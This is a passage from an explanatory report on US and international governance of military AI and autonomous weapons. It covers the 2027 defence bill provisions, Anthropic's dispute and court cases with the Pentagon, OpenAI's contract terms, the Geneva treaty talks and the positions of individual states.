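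None of these proposals has a strong outside enforcer. Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money, but it usually depends on the Pentagon to tell it that something has gone wrong. Someone harmed by a strike abroad would struggle to bring a case in an American court. The joint resolution in Gillibrand's bill is stronger than a reporting duty because the Pentagon would need a vote in Congress before fielding the weapon.

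### The House draft and the compromise

The House draft left more to the Pentagon. According to the House Armed Services Committee, it included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and a programme for reporting AI incidents. Basumallik and colleagues write that the Pentagon would have a year to update its policy and would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. This requirement would help investigators find out who was responsible, but it sets few limits on what those people may authorise.

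Negotiators released a compromise text on 8 December 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). It draws on the Senate committee's draft and the bill that the House passed in July. Negotiators can keep, rewrite or drop any section, so the committee's June provisions on human judgment, manual fallback and nuclear launch may not become law as written. The compromise also needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

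Several section headings in the compromise text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* bear directly on oversight. One covers deputy directors for the operational testing office and the "availability of annual reports". If that section requires the office to publish the reports it took off its website, outsiders will regain one of the few ways to learn how weapons perform. Other sections cover autonomous defences against small drones and "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels.

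Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to revisit it. An expiry date would suit rules about testing methods or software records better than a ban on AI deciding nuclear launch. The reason for that ban doesn't depend on how good current models are, and a deadlocked Congress could let it lapse by accident.

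### Anthropic's refusal and the court cases

Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems.

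Anthropic's weapons limit covered only a small part of the military's use of AI. Commanders could still use Claude for analysis and planning, and they did so in the Iran war, which began the day after Trump's order. The limit would not have affected a strike like the one at Minab, where people approved the target.

The government argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board. If a company can forbid one use today, it might forbid another during a war, when units that depend on its model have no time to replace it. Pentagon officials also said they did not want to use AI for either use Anthropic had ruled out, so the dispute was largely about who gets to set the limit.

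This argument is strong against a company that could interrupt a military operation, but weaker against one that states its terms before the sale, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. It also doesn't explain why the government had to label the company a security risk when it could have ended the contract. If elected officials should set the limits, those limits belong most naturally in a statute. An appointed secretary issued the January policy, and his department can change the Directive.

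A company's limits are also a poor substitute for law. They apply only to that company's models, they may be hard to check on classified networks, and a later chief executive can drop them.

The government made the designation under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the company made this request on 13 October.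 The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings have opposite outcomes, but both can be in force because they concern separate designations. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The appeals ruling could still discourage other companies from setting limits, because almost any company that updates its own model can influence it to some degree.

### OpenAI's contract

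OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published allow the department to use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The clause's effect depends mostly on the condition at its end. The Directive requires human judgment, not human control, so the clause, read literally, may forbid very little that the Pentagon's rules don't already forbid. OpenAI has said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the Directive later would not weaken the clause. But the 2023 Directive was already permissive on this point.

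OpenAI's stronger safeguard may be technical. The company said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, and involve its own security-cleared staff. Cloud-only access would keep the models from choosing targets for a drone that has lost its link, because the drone couldn't reach them. It would not by itself keep a model at headquarters from assigning targets to connected drones. Protection against that would depend on OpenAI's safety software and on how both sides interpret the contract.

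### The treaty talks and the "two-tier" proposal

Governments have negotiated mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. A group of experts has met in Geneva since 2017, and its latest task was to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block a treaty mandate at November's review conference.

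Many governments favour a draft known as the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would ban weapons whose effects users can't control or foresee. Weapons that can comply with the law of war would remain legal, but only with limits on their targets and on where and for how long they are used, and with rules on the human role.

The treaty would sort weapons by whether an army may use them at all, whereas the graduated model that armed forces might adopt sorts jobs by how much a machine may do. A drone could be legal under the treaty but have authority only to navigate, because its commander wants a person to choose every target. Software like Lavender would fall outside both parts of the treaty if it only nominated people and left the attack to others, but it would still belong in the graduated model's advisory tier.

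Governments that agree to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others can still disagree widely about which to ban. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so that ban would barely constrain them. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out systems that some armies might buy. Most of a treaty's effect therefore depends on which weapons negotiators ban and which they only regulate.

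### Where governments stand

| State | Position on new rules |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes a binding treaty and rejects the term "human control" |
| Russia | Holds that existing law is enough and opposes a treaty |
| China | Supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines very narrowly |
| India | Considers a binding treaty premature and prefers to keep talks under the weapons convention |
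| Britain | Sees no need for a new treaty but promises context-appropriate human involvement |
| France | Supports the two-tier approach, with a ban on weapons outside human control |

China's position sounds closer to the campaigners' than America's does, but its definition is so narrow that it may restrict China very little. The United States has published much more detailed rules for its own forces than China has, but refuses to let a treaty bind those forces. Without public rules or inspections, outsiders can't tell which country is more cautious in practice.

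The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, so its votes show how few states are opposed. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. The United States voted for it but opposed the 2025 resolution, after the change of administration. These resolutions call for talks and reports but don't require any army to change a weapon.

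Support has also weakened at the summits on responsible military AI, which produce voluntary statements covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. The United States and China both endorsed the statement in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the one in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the statement at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present supported it, including Britain and France.

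Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, without the states that oppose it. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Britain and France joined both treaties, while the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set stricter limits than any consensus text and might discourage some companies and allies from helping to build the banned weapons. But it would not bind the states with the largest programmes, and a government that fears one of those states may hesitate to sign.
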